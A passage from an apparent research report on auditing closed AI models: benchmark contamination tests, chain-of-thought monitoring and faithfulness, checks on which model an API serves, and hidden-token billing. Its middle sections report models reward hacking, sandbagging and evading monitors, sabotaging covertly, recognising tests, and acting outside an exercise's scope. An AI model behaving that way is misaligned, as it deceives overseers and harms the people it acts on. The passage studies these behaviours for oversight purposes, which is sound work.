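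The method's average AUC was 0.70 on eight models, compared with 0.60 for perplexity and 0.47 for CDD. For four of the models, the unseen problems came from different sources than the training problems, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the result. For the other four, both groups contained the same type of puzzle, and the average was still 0.68. This accuracy is useful for comparing large groups of questions, but too low to support accusing a developer of training on a particular question.

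The method compares complete solutions, so hiding the reasoning removes most of this signal. A commercial model might reply "42" every time because it was trained on the problem or because the problem is easy for it, and the replies don't show which. Summaries of the reasoning are a poor replacement when a different model writes them, because their wording partly reflects that model's style.

### Comparing scores with a freshly written twin

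A twin test measures how much test questions in the training data inflate a model's score. Researchers write new questions that match an existing test in style and difficulty, then compare the model's scores on the two sets. They need only the final answers, so the method works even if the model refuses to recite text, or the API withholds log-probabilities or hides reasoning.

The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 school mathematics problems that Scale AI, a data company, had people write in 2024 to match those in GSM8K. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading commercial models of the time showed little or no gap. Models that gave GSM8K's questions a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, which supports contamination as part of the explanation. The researchers could check this relationship only on models that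 returned the probabilities.

A gap between a model's scores on the original and new tests doesn't prove that it trained on the original. The new questions may be harder, or the developer may have trained the model on many imitations of the original test without using any of its questions. Researchers can check difficulty by giving both tests to people, or to models released before the original test. A model that did train on the original may show no gap if it would have solved every question anyway, in which case the contamination didn't inflate its score.

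Twin tests also need many questions. If a model scores about 90% on both GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, and a 1,200-problem twin, the margin of error on the gap is about 2.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. If a model solves half the problems in each of two years of a 30-problem competition such as AIME, the margin is about 25 points. Running the model repeatedly on the same problems reduces sampling noise, but not the chance that one year's problems happened to suit the model better.

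GSM1k's problems were initially private because a matched test no longer helps detect training on the original once developers can train on both. Each new generation of models may then need a new matched test, and writing one for a graduate-level test takes experts far longer than writing school mathematics problems.

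## Reading a model's reasoning

A model's reasoning sometimes gives the clearest sign that it remembers a test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a standard set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a fix to a public software project. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One involved the web framework Django, and its tests, which the model couldn't see, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI could not have told from the finished code alone whether the model had remembered the parameter or guessed it.

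### What else a trace can reveal

Evaluators also look for reward hacking, where a model satisfies the grading program without doing the task, for example by writing the expected output into its code. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models often state such plans explicitly in their reasoning, with phrases like "Let's hack". But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on one coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while GPT-6 Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organization.

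A trace can show that a model suspects it is being tested, in which case its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so it might have behaved better only because it recognized the test. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. This check requires the traces, and it misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down.

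Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios. Astra showed awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5, which showed awareness in 27.7% of samples at the high setting.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is especially hard to detect from an answer, because a wrong choice looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then had another model read the reasoning for questions that each model normally got right but now got wrong. This monitor recognized nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, even when OpenAI had told Sol to avoid detection, but fewer than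 11% of Astra's under the same instruction.

A model's reasoning can help show whether the model or the task is to blame for a failure. One programming task asked for a change to a code-checking tool, but its tests imported a function called "get_annotation" that the description never mentioned. Many correct solutions failed because they had no function with that name. A sound plan in the reasoning trace followed by this kind of failure suggests that the task is broken. To establish how common such flaws were, OpenAI didn't rely on traces but had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI recommended a replacement benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

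Traces also help separate a misunderstanding from a knowing violation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose results appear in the Astra system card, gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 runs where the rules didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as attacking open-source projects. In a group of runs chosen because they were likely to produce this behaviour, Astra always reasoned about what was in scope, so it had not overlooked the question. It also often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, so AISI could not tell whether it would do the same to real targets.

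### How much monitors gain from the reasoning

Companies can't read millions of traces by hand, so they use a monitor, usually another language model that reads a run and flags suspicious behaviour. In an early experiment, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a weaker model to look for reward hacking in a stronger model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues cite the result as evidence that monitors that read a model's reasoning can catch more than monitors that see only its actions.

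OpenAI later built a broader set of tests, most of which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released to other researchers. In each test, the monitor has to answer a question about what the model did:

| Type of test | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a planted change, such as a hint, influenced the answer |
| Process | Which steps the model took, such as the theorems it used on a mathematics problem |
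| Outcome property | Whether the result has a certain property, such as code that games its tests |

The score is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Intervention tests must adjust for answers the model would have given anyway. Suppose a model picks option C in 20% of attempts without a hint and 80% with it. The hint accounts for 60 of those 80 percentage points, so a monitor should attribute only three quarters of the C answers to it.

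Chance can also make a hint look effective, because each condition has only 30 samples. In one training run, monitorability on a sandbagging test seemed to fall. Guan and colleagues traced the drop to noise, because the model had nearly stopped sandbagging and the monitor was checking ordinary mistakes for sandbagging. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether the intervention had an effect and the rest to score the monitor.

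In the system card, OpenAI compares three monitors on these tests. One reads only the reasoning, one sees only the actions and outputs, and one sees everything. The two that read the reasoning did substantially better than the one that didn't, and scores generally rose with trace length. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol with both monitors that read the reasoning at most trace lengths, mainly because its traces were shorter, often left out the evidence, and were sometimes almost empty.

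Astra scored higher than Sol with the actions-only monitor, but only some of the gain was a real improvement. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures while doing another task, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less skilfully. On two other tests, Astra did improve on Sol, because its final answers more often acknowledged the planted influence.

A model's actions reveal more than its reasoning when the actions themselves are incriminating. OpenAI gave the models ordinary coding tasks along with a secret instruction to sabotage company systems and hide it. Monitors that had access to the actions were significantly better at detecting the sabotage than the monitor that had access only to the reasoning. A specialized monitor that had access to everything caught almost all of it.

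In another experiment, Astra was told to attack a decoy server. The monitor that saw only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack until OpenAI told the model that its reasoning was being monitored. Its detection rate then fell substantially, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no reasoning. The monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

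The value of reasoning therefore depends on the mix of cases, and an average can conceal this. *A False Average* (2026) gave a monitor the same actions with different versions of the reasoning and found that its overall accuracy overstated its performance on cases where the actions alone don't reveal the cheating. For example, suppose nine in ten hacks are visible in the actions, and a monitor catches 98% of those and 40% of the rest. It catches 92% overall but misses most of the hacks that aren't visible in the actions.

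Even a capable monitor can miss cheating if the reasoning trace doesn't show it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models with flawed rewards until they gamed the grader in at least 59% of coding runs and at least 93% of runs on two other kinds of task. The comparison models did so 5% of the time on average. A monitor based on GPT-5.6 Luna read the reasoning and mostly missed the cheating, because the models either wrote that they would comply or wrote very little. Using Luna instead of the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini raised two monitoring scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, so the missing evidence was probably a bigger problem than the monitor's ability.

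### Hints that models use without mentioning

A trace is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested faithfulness by planting hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, which suggests it used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the trace would have looked to a reader like an independent argument for the answer.

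The strongest reply came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argued that the hints were too easy. A model can take in "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so it has little reason to mention the hint. METR therefore added clues that required some reasoning. One, disguised as a programmer's note, gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

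METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems that have whole-number answers, which made guessing impractical. It kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR had the model solve the clues with and without reasoning to see whether it needed reasoning to understand them.

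METR's results were very different from Chen and colleagues'. Among 21,272 runs where the model had to reason to use the clue, METR found only three where the trace plausibly contained neither the main steps nor any mention of the clue. A monitor that saw the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, caught 99.3% of clue use and wrongly flagged 3.8% of solutions that didn't use it. It caught about 99% even when the clue was simple enough to use without reasoning. A trace that never mentions a clue can still show that the model used it, for example by jumping to an answer without deriving it.

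Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt that pushed models to use them. This prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. The monitor's false-alarm rate of 3.8% is a problem when misbehaviour is rare. If ten runs in 10,000 involved cheating, the monitor would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 380 runs with no cheating.

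Later work mostly supports METR's explanation. Dhoot (2026) tested 11 models from six families and found that they often followed simple hints without saying so. When a hint required computation, they followed it at close to the baseline rate. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman, 2025) found that larger token budgets raised the rate at which models mentioned hints to as much as 90% in some settings. Many traces that failed the hint test also passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them for some models.

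### Why difficult tasks leave more evidence

Korbak and colleagues give a reason to expect a model's written reasoning to reveal more on hard tasks. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A long calculation in which each step depends on the last can't fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. They distinguish this necessity from a tendency to think aloud, which a model could suppress or lose through training.

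Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, the steps may be unsound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of school mathematics, found that correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, and more often on harder problems. A trace that is good evidence that a model used a clue can therefore still be poor evidence that its argument is valid.

A trace can also omit steps without hindering a monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that knows this fact can still follow the trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility and coverage instead of faithfulness. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer.

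The range of tasks that require written reasoning is shrinking. AISI measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long a person would need to solve them. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol could solve 3.6-minute problems half the time, and Astra could do the same with 30.9-minute problems, although AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Models are also gaining control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that current models struggled to control their reasoning even when told that someone was monitoring them. Six months later, the Astra system card described a test in which models must follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When OpenAI told Astra not to reason about a history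 question, it filled the trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

A model that can control its reasoning isn't always harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and ease of monitoring across 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the kind of instruction and the monitoring test.

Astra also couldn't hide reasoning that it needed. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that took 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. It solved some of them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always noticed the secret work. The argument from necessity still seems to hold for long calculations, but it offers little reassurance about misbehaviour that requires no more thought than a history question.

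### Using the summary as evidence

All these experiments used full traces. Outsiders can repeat them on models whose reasoning is open. *Lie to Me* (2026), for example, ran the hint test on 12 models through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers. With most leading commercial models, outsiders would have to read a summary instead.

A second model writes the reasoning summary, and the providers have not published its prompt or how often it omits or distorts something important, so measurements based on summaries have an unknown error. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions a planted hint in 60% of cases and the summarizer keeps 70% of those mentions. A researcher would measure a rate of 42%, the same as if the model mentioned the hint in 42% of cases and the summarizer kept every mention. The provider could then switch to a summarizer that keeps 90% of mentions without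 announcing it, and the measured rate would rise to 54% even though the model had not changed.

Very little research compares providers' summaries with the reasoning traces they summarize. The only direct comparison seems to be in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), which examined 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol on competition mathematics and found that some summaries missed the substance of the reasoning. Thirty-three traces are too few to establish an error rate, and mathematics problems don't test whether a summary would preserve a plan to cheat. The tests in OpenAI's system card could fill this gap if they were run on a monitor that reads only the summaries, but none of its three monitors does.

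Summaries can also be missing altogether. AISI found that the API failed to return up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries in long simulated cyber exercises. AISI had planned to use such summaries for monitoring, and warned that gaps this large could undermine that monitoring.

When an API returns a summary of the model's reasoning, the summary may be easier to read than the original. AISI describes Astra's raw reasoning as compressed but generally understandable, with some unclear phrases. A summary has to omit these phrases or replace them with a guess at their meaning, and the reader can't tell which happened.

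Summaries are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a summary describes a plan to hard-code the expected output, the trace probably contains one, and the researcher can check the code. If the summary doesn't mention such a plan, the model may not have had one or may not have written it down, or the summarizer may have left it out.

### Asking the model to show its work

Some Claude models may refuse to write their internal reasoning in the answer. When a model explains itself in the answer, the explanation is a different text from the reasoning trace. The model writes it after the trace, when it may already have decided what to say.

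Korbak and colleagues explain that developers usually reward a model's reasoning only for leading to a good result, but train its visible output to look helpful and harmless. Training therefore puts more pressure on the model to omit an unflattering motive from its visible explanation than from its reasoning trace.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small models that pass text through the same layers several times. The prompts included cues planted to influence the models' answers and asked for a brief explanation with each answer. In several cases, the reasoning openly linked the answer to the cue, but the explanation left the link out. These cases were hand-picked from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, so they don't show how often larger models do this. Monitors given only the final answer did much worse than those given the reasoning.

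Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. In the economics experiment described earlier, Akimitsu added the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." to half the prompts, and accuracy rose by about six percentage points. A researcher who adds such a request to get around hidden reasoning is therefore testing the model under slightly different conditions.

The explanations were also a poor guide to errors. When Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to the problems, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share in which the final answer followed from the explanation fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%. A reader who checked only whether the answer followed from the explanation would have missed most of the decline in correct reasoning.

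### What customers can still observe

Several kinds of evidence don't depend on the text of the reasoning:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Count of reasoning tokens | Whether the model reasoned, and roughly how much | What it reasoned about |
| Tool calls and their results | Files the model read, commands it ran and errors it met | Whether a harmful step was deliberate |
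| Final state of files and systems | Whether the model did the task or damaged something | Why it did so |
| Answers over many attempts | How a hint or a change of wording affects behaviour | Which individual answers it affected |

Token counts can show that a model's behaviour changed, but not why. Astra wrote substantially fewer reasoning tokens after OpenAI told it about the monitor. A customer comparing counts with and without that message could have seen the drop, but not whether the model was hiding something or had found a quicker solution.

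Tool calls are more informative, especially for customers who run the tools themselves and can record every command. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can flag highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning. For subtler failures, such as weak safety research, OpenAI says that a monitor may not be able to tell deliberate sabotage from an honest mistake by the actions alone.

Researchers can measure the average effect of a hint on any commercial model by asking the same question repeatedly with and without it. If the model chooses C in 20% of attempts without the hint and 80% with it, the hint clearly affects the answer, whatever the trace contains. Researchers need the trace to find out whether the model acknowledged the hint's influence in its reasoning.

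Answers can also show that a model remembers a solution. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the programming tasks for up to 15 turns each, adjusting its approach as it went. All three reproduced parts of original fixes or task descriptions, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. Reproducing this material doesn't prove that a model used it when solving the task, though GPT-5.2's trace suggested that it did in the Django example.

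Broken tasks are the easiest problem to find without the model's reasoning trace. The test log for the code-checking task showed that the program had failed to import "get_annotation", and an engineer could compare that name with the task description.

Sandbagging and test awareness are the hardest to detect from outside. On WMDP, even the first stage of OpenAI's general-purpose monitoring system, which had access to the whole run, caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors. Only the specialized monitor of the reasoning did well, until Astra tried to evade it. For test awareness, a researcher can compare a model's behaviour in realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same task. A difference suggests that the model recognized one of them as a test. If it behaves the same in both, it may have recognized both or neither.

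## Checking which model was served and what was billed

Researchers publish benchmark scores under a model's name, but a customer can't see which model produced the answers. They might have come from a newer version, a cheaper substitute or the named model with altered settings. The customer also pays for reasoning tokens but can't count them.

### How the served model can change

Many customers reach a model through a company that didn't build it. Hosting companies run open-weight models on their own machines, and resellers pass requests on to several developers' APIs. Either can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. A host can also quantize a model, storing its parameters with less precision so that it needs less memory. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from the same year that found unofficial resellers making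 false claims about their models.

Developers also change models by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025, which degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A benchmark run on Claude at that time would have partly measured the faults.

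A customer can detect changes over time by comparing a model's output with its own earlier output. Detecting a substitute requires a trusted reference, such as downloaded weights for an open model or the developer's own API for a reseller. Customers who buy a closed model directly from its developer have no independent reference, so they can notice a later change but can't tell whether the model matched its description from the start.

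### What one token's log-probabilities reveal

Log-probabilities let customers detect a change to a model from few replies, because fine-tuning or quantization usually alters parameters throughout the model, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated prompts. If a token's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.57, its log-probability moves from −0.511 to −0.562, which a customer can read from a single reply. A customer who could only count how often the token appeared would need about 4,200 replies before the change and 4,200 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing.

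Comparing log-probabilities is difficult because identical requests don't return identical values. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how it rounds its calculations. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that each token's log-probability fluctuated around an average. A test has to check whether the averages have moved by more than the usual noise, because flagging every difference would raise constant false alarms.

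Their test sends "x", requests one token of output and records the top-k log-probabilities. It does this ten times before a suspected change and ten times after. It then averages each token's log-probability within each group and takes the mean gap over all *n* tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\text{before}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{after}}\right|$$

If three tokens have averages of −0.40, −1.50 and −2.80 before and −0.52, −1.30 and −2.95 after, the gaps are 0.12, 0.20 and 0.15, and *S* is about 0.157. To check whether that is more than noise, the test repeatedly shuffles the 20 replies into two random groups of ten and recalculates *S*. As in the contamination test based on question order, the p-value depends on how many shuffles produce a value at least as large as the original.

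The researchers tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They compared it with two text-only tests. One measured accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, and the other was model equality testing, which compares samples of longer replies. The costs below are for sending each test's prompts once an hour for a year:

| Test | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
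| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is clearer than the difference in accuracy, since the margins of error for the top two tests overlap. However, log-probabilities were much better at detecting small changes. They reliably revealed the removal of about one in 1,000 of a model's parameters, while the algebra test required the removal of one in 16 and model equality testing required the removal of half.

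Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay fixed. None affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius, two hosting companies, declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The method can't tell a new model from new hardware or software, and one suspected change was probably only a difference in how the provider labelled its tokens.

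The method's main weakness is that it needs log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned them, and most leading models no longer do.

### Comparing two samples of text

Without log-probabilities, a tester has to infer a change in the model from a change in its replies. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare a sample of replies from the API with a sample from a trusted copy of the model. In their main experiments, they used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and compared up to 50 tokens of each reply. Each sample had 250 replies, an average of ten per prompt.

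The test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. It averages this count over pairs within the trusted sample (*k*ₚₚ), pairs within the API sample (*k*_QQ) and pairs with one reply from each (*k*_PQ):

$$D = k_{PP} + k_{QQ} - 2k_{PQ}$$

Suppose two trusted replies match at 12 positions on average, two API replies at 14, and one of each at 11. The distance *D* is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If both samples came from the same model, *D* would be close to zero. The tester can again shuffle the replies to see how large a distance chance alone produces.

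With 250 replies in each sample and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models. It detected nearly every swap between different models. Swaps within the Llama family were the hardest to detect, and it caught about three in four of them.

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that nine companies offered for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The replies were less varied than they should have been, so altered sampling settings could partly explain this. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded that company, and the team says it did not share its results with any provider before publication.

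### Providers that try to avoid detection

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, assume a provider that hides a substitution. One tactic is to mix replies from the real model with replies from a cheaper one. When 20% of the replies came from an 8-bit version of a large Llama model, model equality testing flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag the real model alone. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit versions less than 20% of the time even without mixing. Gao and colleagues had found that the test detected 8-bit models well, and the reason for the disagreement isn't clear.

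Other text-based checks did no better. Classifiers trained on thousands of replies were right about half the time when guessing whether a reply came from the original or the quantized model. Asking a model to identify itself usually revealed its family but not its size or precision, and a hidden instruction could make it name another developer.

Benchmark scores often failed to reveal quantization too. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. A gap that small also means the substitution did little harm on this test. But smaller models can lose more. Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

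A provider could also recognize published test questions and send only those to the advertised model. The benchmark score would then be accurate for that model but not for the service ordinary customers receive.

Ordinary variation rules out the simplest check, which is to set the temperature to zero and compare the API's reply word for word with a local copy's. When Cai and colleagues tried this with two open models and 100 prompts, the API services' replies never exactly matched those from the local copies. They regard log-probabilities as the strongest software check, but users need a copy of the model to produce reference values. Secure hardware that certifies which weights and software are running would be more reliable. In their test it reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load, but the provider has to install it.

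### Cheaper text-only tests

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) use run-to-run variation to detect changes to a model. They look for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At a temperature of zero, tiny rounding differences make the model switch between the two from one request to the next. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one token then appears every time.

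One method of detecting changes to the model behind an API uses five prompts for which two output tokens are nearly tied in probability. It collects 50 reference replies to each prompt from each endpoint and later requests three more replies to each. If the ties are even, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same token three times on one prompt, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of doing so on all five. On altered versions of small open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, and a year of hourly checks cost $2.20. The closest text-only competitor reached 0.88 for $67.

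The researchers monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

This method suits inexpensive open-weight models better than the leading closed ones. It failed on two gpt-oss endpoints because Amazon's API hid the reasoning, which contains the first token the model writes. It also works best at a temperature of zero, and Anthropic doesn't let users change the temperature on its newer models. Since API version 2026-10-21, Anthropic has also rejected requests that set a temperature on older models.

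Miao and colleagues' test needs only short final answers, so it can cover newer closed models. It asks a model to choose from a small set of options, such as numbers, letters or colours, because different models tend to favour different options even when told to choose at random. The tester collects 1,000 answers to each of five questions from the official API, then 50 answers to each from the reseller. If the official model chooses 7 in 60% of its answers and the reseller's does so in 30%, chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in 100,000. The test combines the evidence from all five questions into one p-value.

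Miao and colleagues tried every possible swap among 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They examined how many requests the test needed for four of these models, and with 250 requests it was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $0.96 for reusable reference answers. The 16 were distinct models, so the results don't show whether the test would detect a lightly quantized copy.

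False alarms are a larger problem. When the researchers kept GPT-6 Sol but added a persona or a long passage of unrelated context, the test flagged it every time. A flag therefore doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model, though it is still useful to a benchmark builder because hidden instructions can change a score. A reseller could also learn to recognize the five questions. *AgentProv* (2026) adapts this kind of comparison to agents by measuring how often a model selects each available tool.

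### What hidden tokens add to a bill

Even a customer who is sure of the model can't check the bill for its reasoning. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 answers a question with 6,000 hidden tokens and 800 visible ones. Miao and colleagues list its price in September 2026 as $20 per million output tokens. Leaving aside the cost of the prompt, the bill for a benchmark of 10,000 such questions would be:

| | Tokens per question | Cost per question | Cost of the benchmark |
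|---|---|---|---|
| Visible answer | 800 | $0.016 | $160 |
| Hidden reasoning | 6,000 | $0.120 | $1,200 |
| Correct total | 6,800 | $0.136 | $1,360 |
| Total with 10% too many hidden tokens | 7,400 | $0.148 | $1,480 |

The overcount would cost $120. A calibration study that asked each question 100 times would overpay by $12,000.

Customers can't detect the error from the visible text. Anthropic warns them that the billed count won't match the tokens they see, and it counts the model's progress notes at full length even though customers receive only a summary. Customers can also pay for hidden reasoning more than once, because most of the newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the conversation and Anthropic charges for it as input in later requests. At Opus 5.5's uncached input price of $4 per million tokens, the 6,000 tokens add $0.024 to each later request, so after five more requests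 the customer has paid twice the original charge for them.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls this kind of deliberate overcharging "token inflation". A provider could report too many tokens, or it could add filler to the trace and count it correctly. Filler is harder to define as cheating because reasoning models often repeat themselves and explore dead ends even when the provider isn't trying to overcharge.

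### Predicting the length of the trace

One way to audit the count is to estimate how much reasoning a question should have needed. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, trained small models to predict the length of a trace from the prompt and the answer. They used traces from DeepSeek R1 and a smaller model distilled from it, where the true lengths are public. These are the results for a predictor with 1.5 billion parameters:

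| Type of question | Predictions within 33% of the true length | Average error per question | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 36.5% | 6.7% |
| Programming | 58.4% | 48.5% | 7.8% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 33.6% | 16.7% |

The predictor could not detect a 10% overcount on a single question. For a true count of 6,000, any prediction between about 4,000 and 8,000 counts as correct in the study. Errors partly cancel over a whole benchmark, but the remaining error of roughly 5% to 17% is too close to 10% to support an accusation of overcounting. An overcount of 50% would be much easier to detect.

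A much simpler predictor, which used only the lengths of the prompt and answer, did better on the total. Its error there was between 1.3% and 2.2%, although its errors on individual questions were as high as 87%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the predictor memorizing the typical lengths in each dataset. It might therefore work for a customer whose questions closely resemble the training examples, but not for a new benchmark.

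Both predictors need genuine traces from the model under audit. For a closed model, the provider would have to release some of the traces it hides.

### Committing to the hidden tokens

Cryptography makes it possible to check a count of reasoning tokens without revealing the whole trace. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the provider turn each reasoning token into a numerical fingerprint and then into a hash, a short code that changes if the fingerprint changes. The provider combines the hashes in pairs and repeats the process on the results until a single code remains. Giving this code to an independent auditor commits the provider to that exact list of tokens.

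The auditor can then ask for any fingerprint along with the neighbouring codes needed to recalculate the final code. For 6,000 tokens, each check needs only 13 neighbouring codes. If the result doesn't match, the provider has changed the list. To catch filler, the auditor also uses a small model to judge whether sampled tokens fit the surrounding passage and whether that passage is relevant to the answer.

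The method detected up to 94.7% of attempts to inflate the token count. But when only 10% of the tokens were fake, as in the benchmark example, it detected 40.1%. Five independent audits would raise the chance of at least one detection to about 92%, but would also raise the chance of falsely accusing an honest provider.

A commitment fixes the list of tokens, but it doesn't prove that the model generated them to answer the question. *Token Inflation* (2026) defeated *CoIn* by reusing or inventing plausible passages of reasoning. This raised the count by an average of 1,469% without detection, which would turn 6,000 tokens into about 94,000. A statistical audit also allowed a net overcount of 50.85%, even when the full reasoning was visible. Visible text alone doesn't determine the count, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way.

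*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a system that produces a cryptographic proof covering the recorded usage, the charge and the request. With a small open model, preparing each proof took about 0.15 seconds and checking it took 0.015 seconds, which suggests that computing time need not prevent the use of such proofs. A proof can confirm that the charge follows from the recorded usage, but it relies on that record being accurate.

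These studies simulate overcounting. They show that it could go unseen, not that any provider does it.

Customers who save the reported token counts can at least detect a sudden change. Suppose the average rises from 6,000 to 6,600 between two runs of the same 10,000 questions. Even if individual counts have a standard deviation of 6,000, the margin of error on the difference is only about 170 tokens, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the increase may be due to the model reasoning for longer rather than to overcounting, and an overcount present from the start would cause no jump.

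A length limit caps the possible loss. Anthropic enforces its limit strictly and counts hidden reasoning toward it, so with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the output charge for an Opus 5.5 request is at most $0.16. But Verma found that setting the limit too low reduces benchmark scores.

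## Access agreements and other ways to restore the measurements

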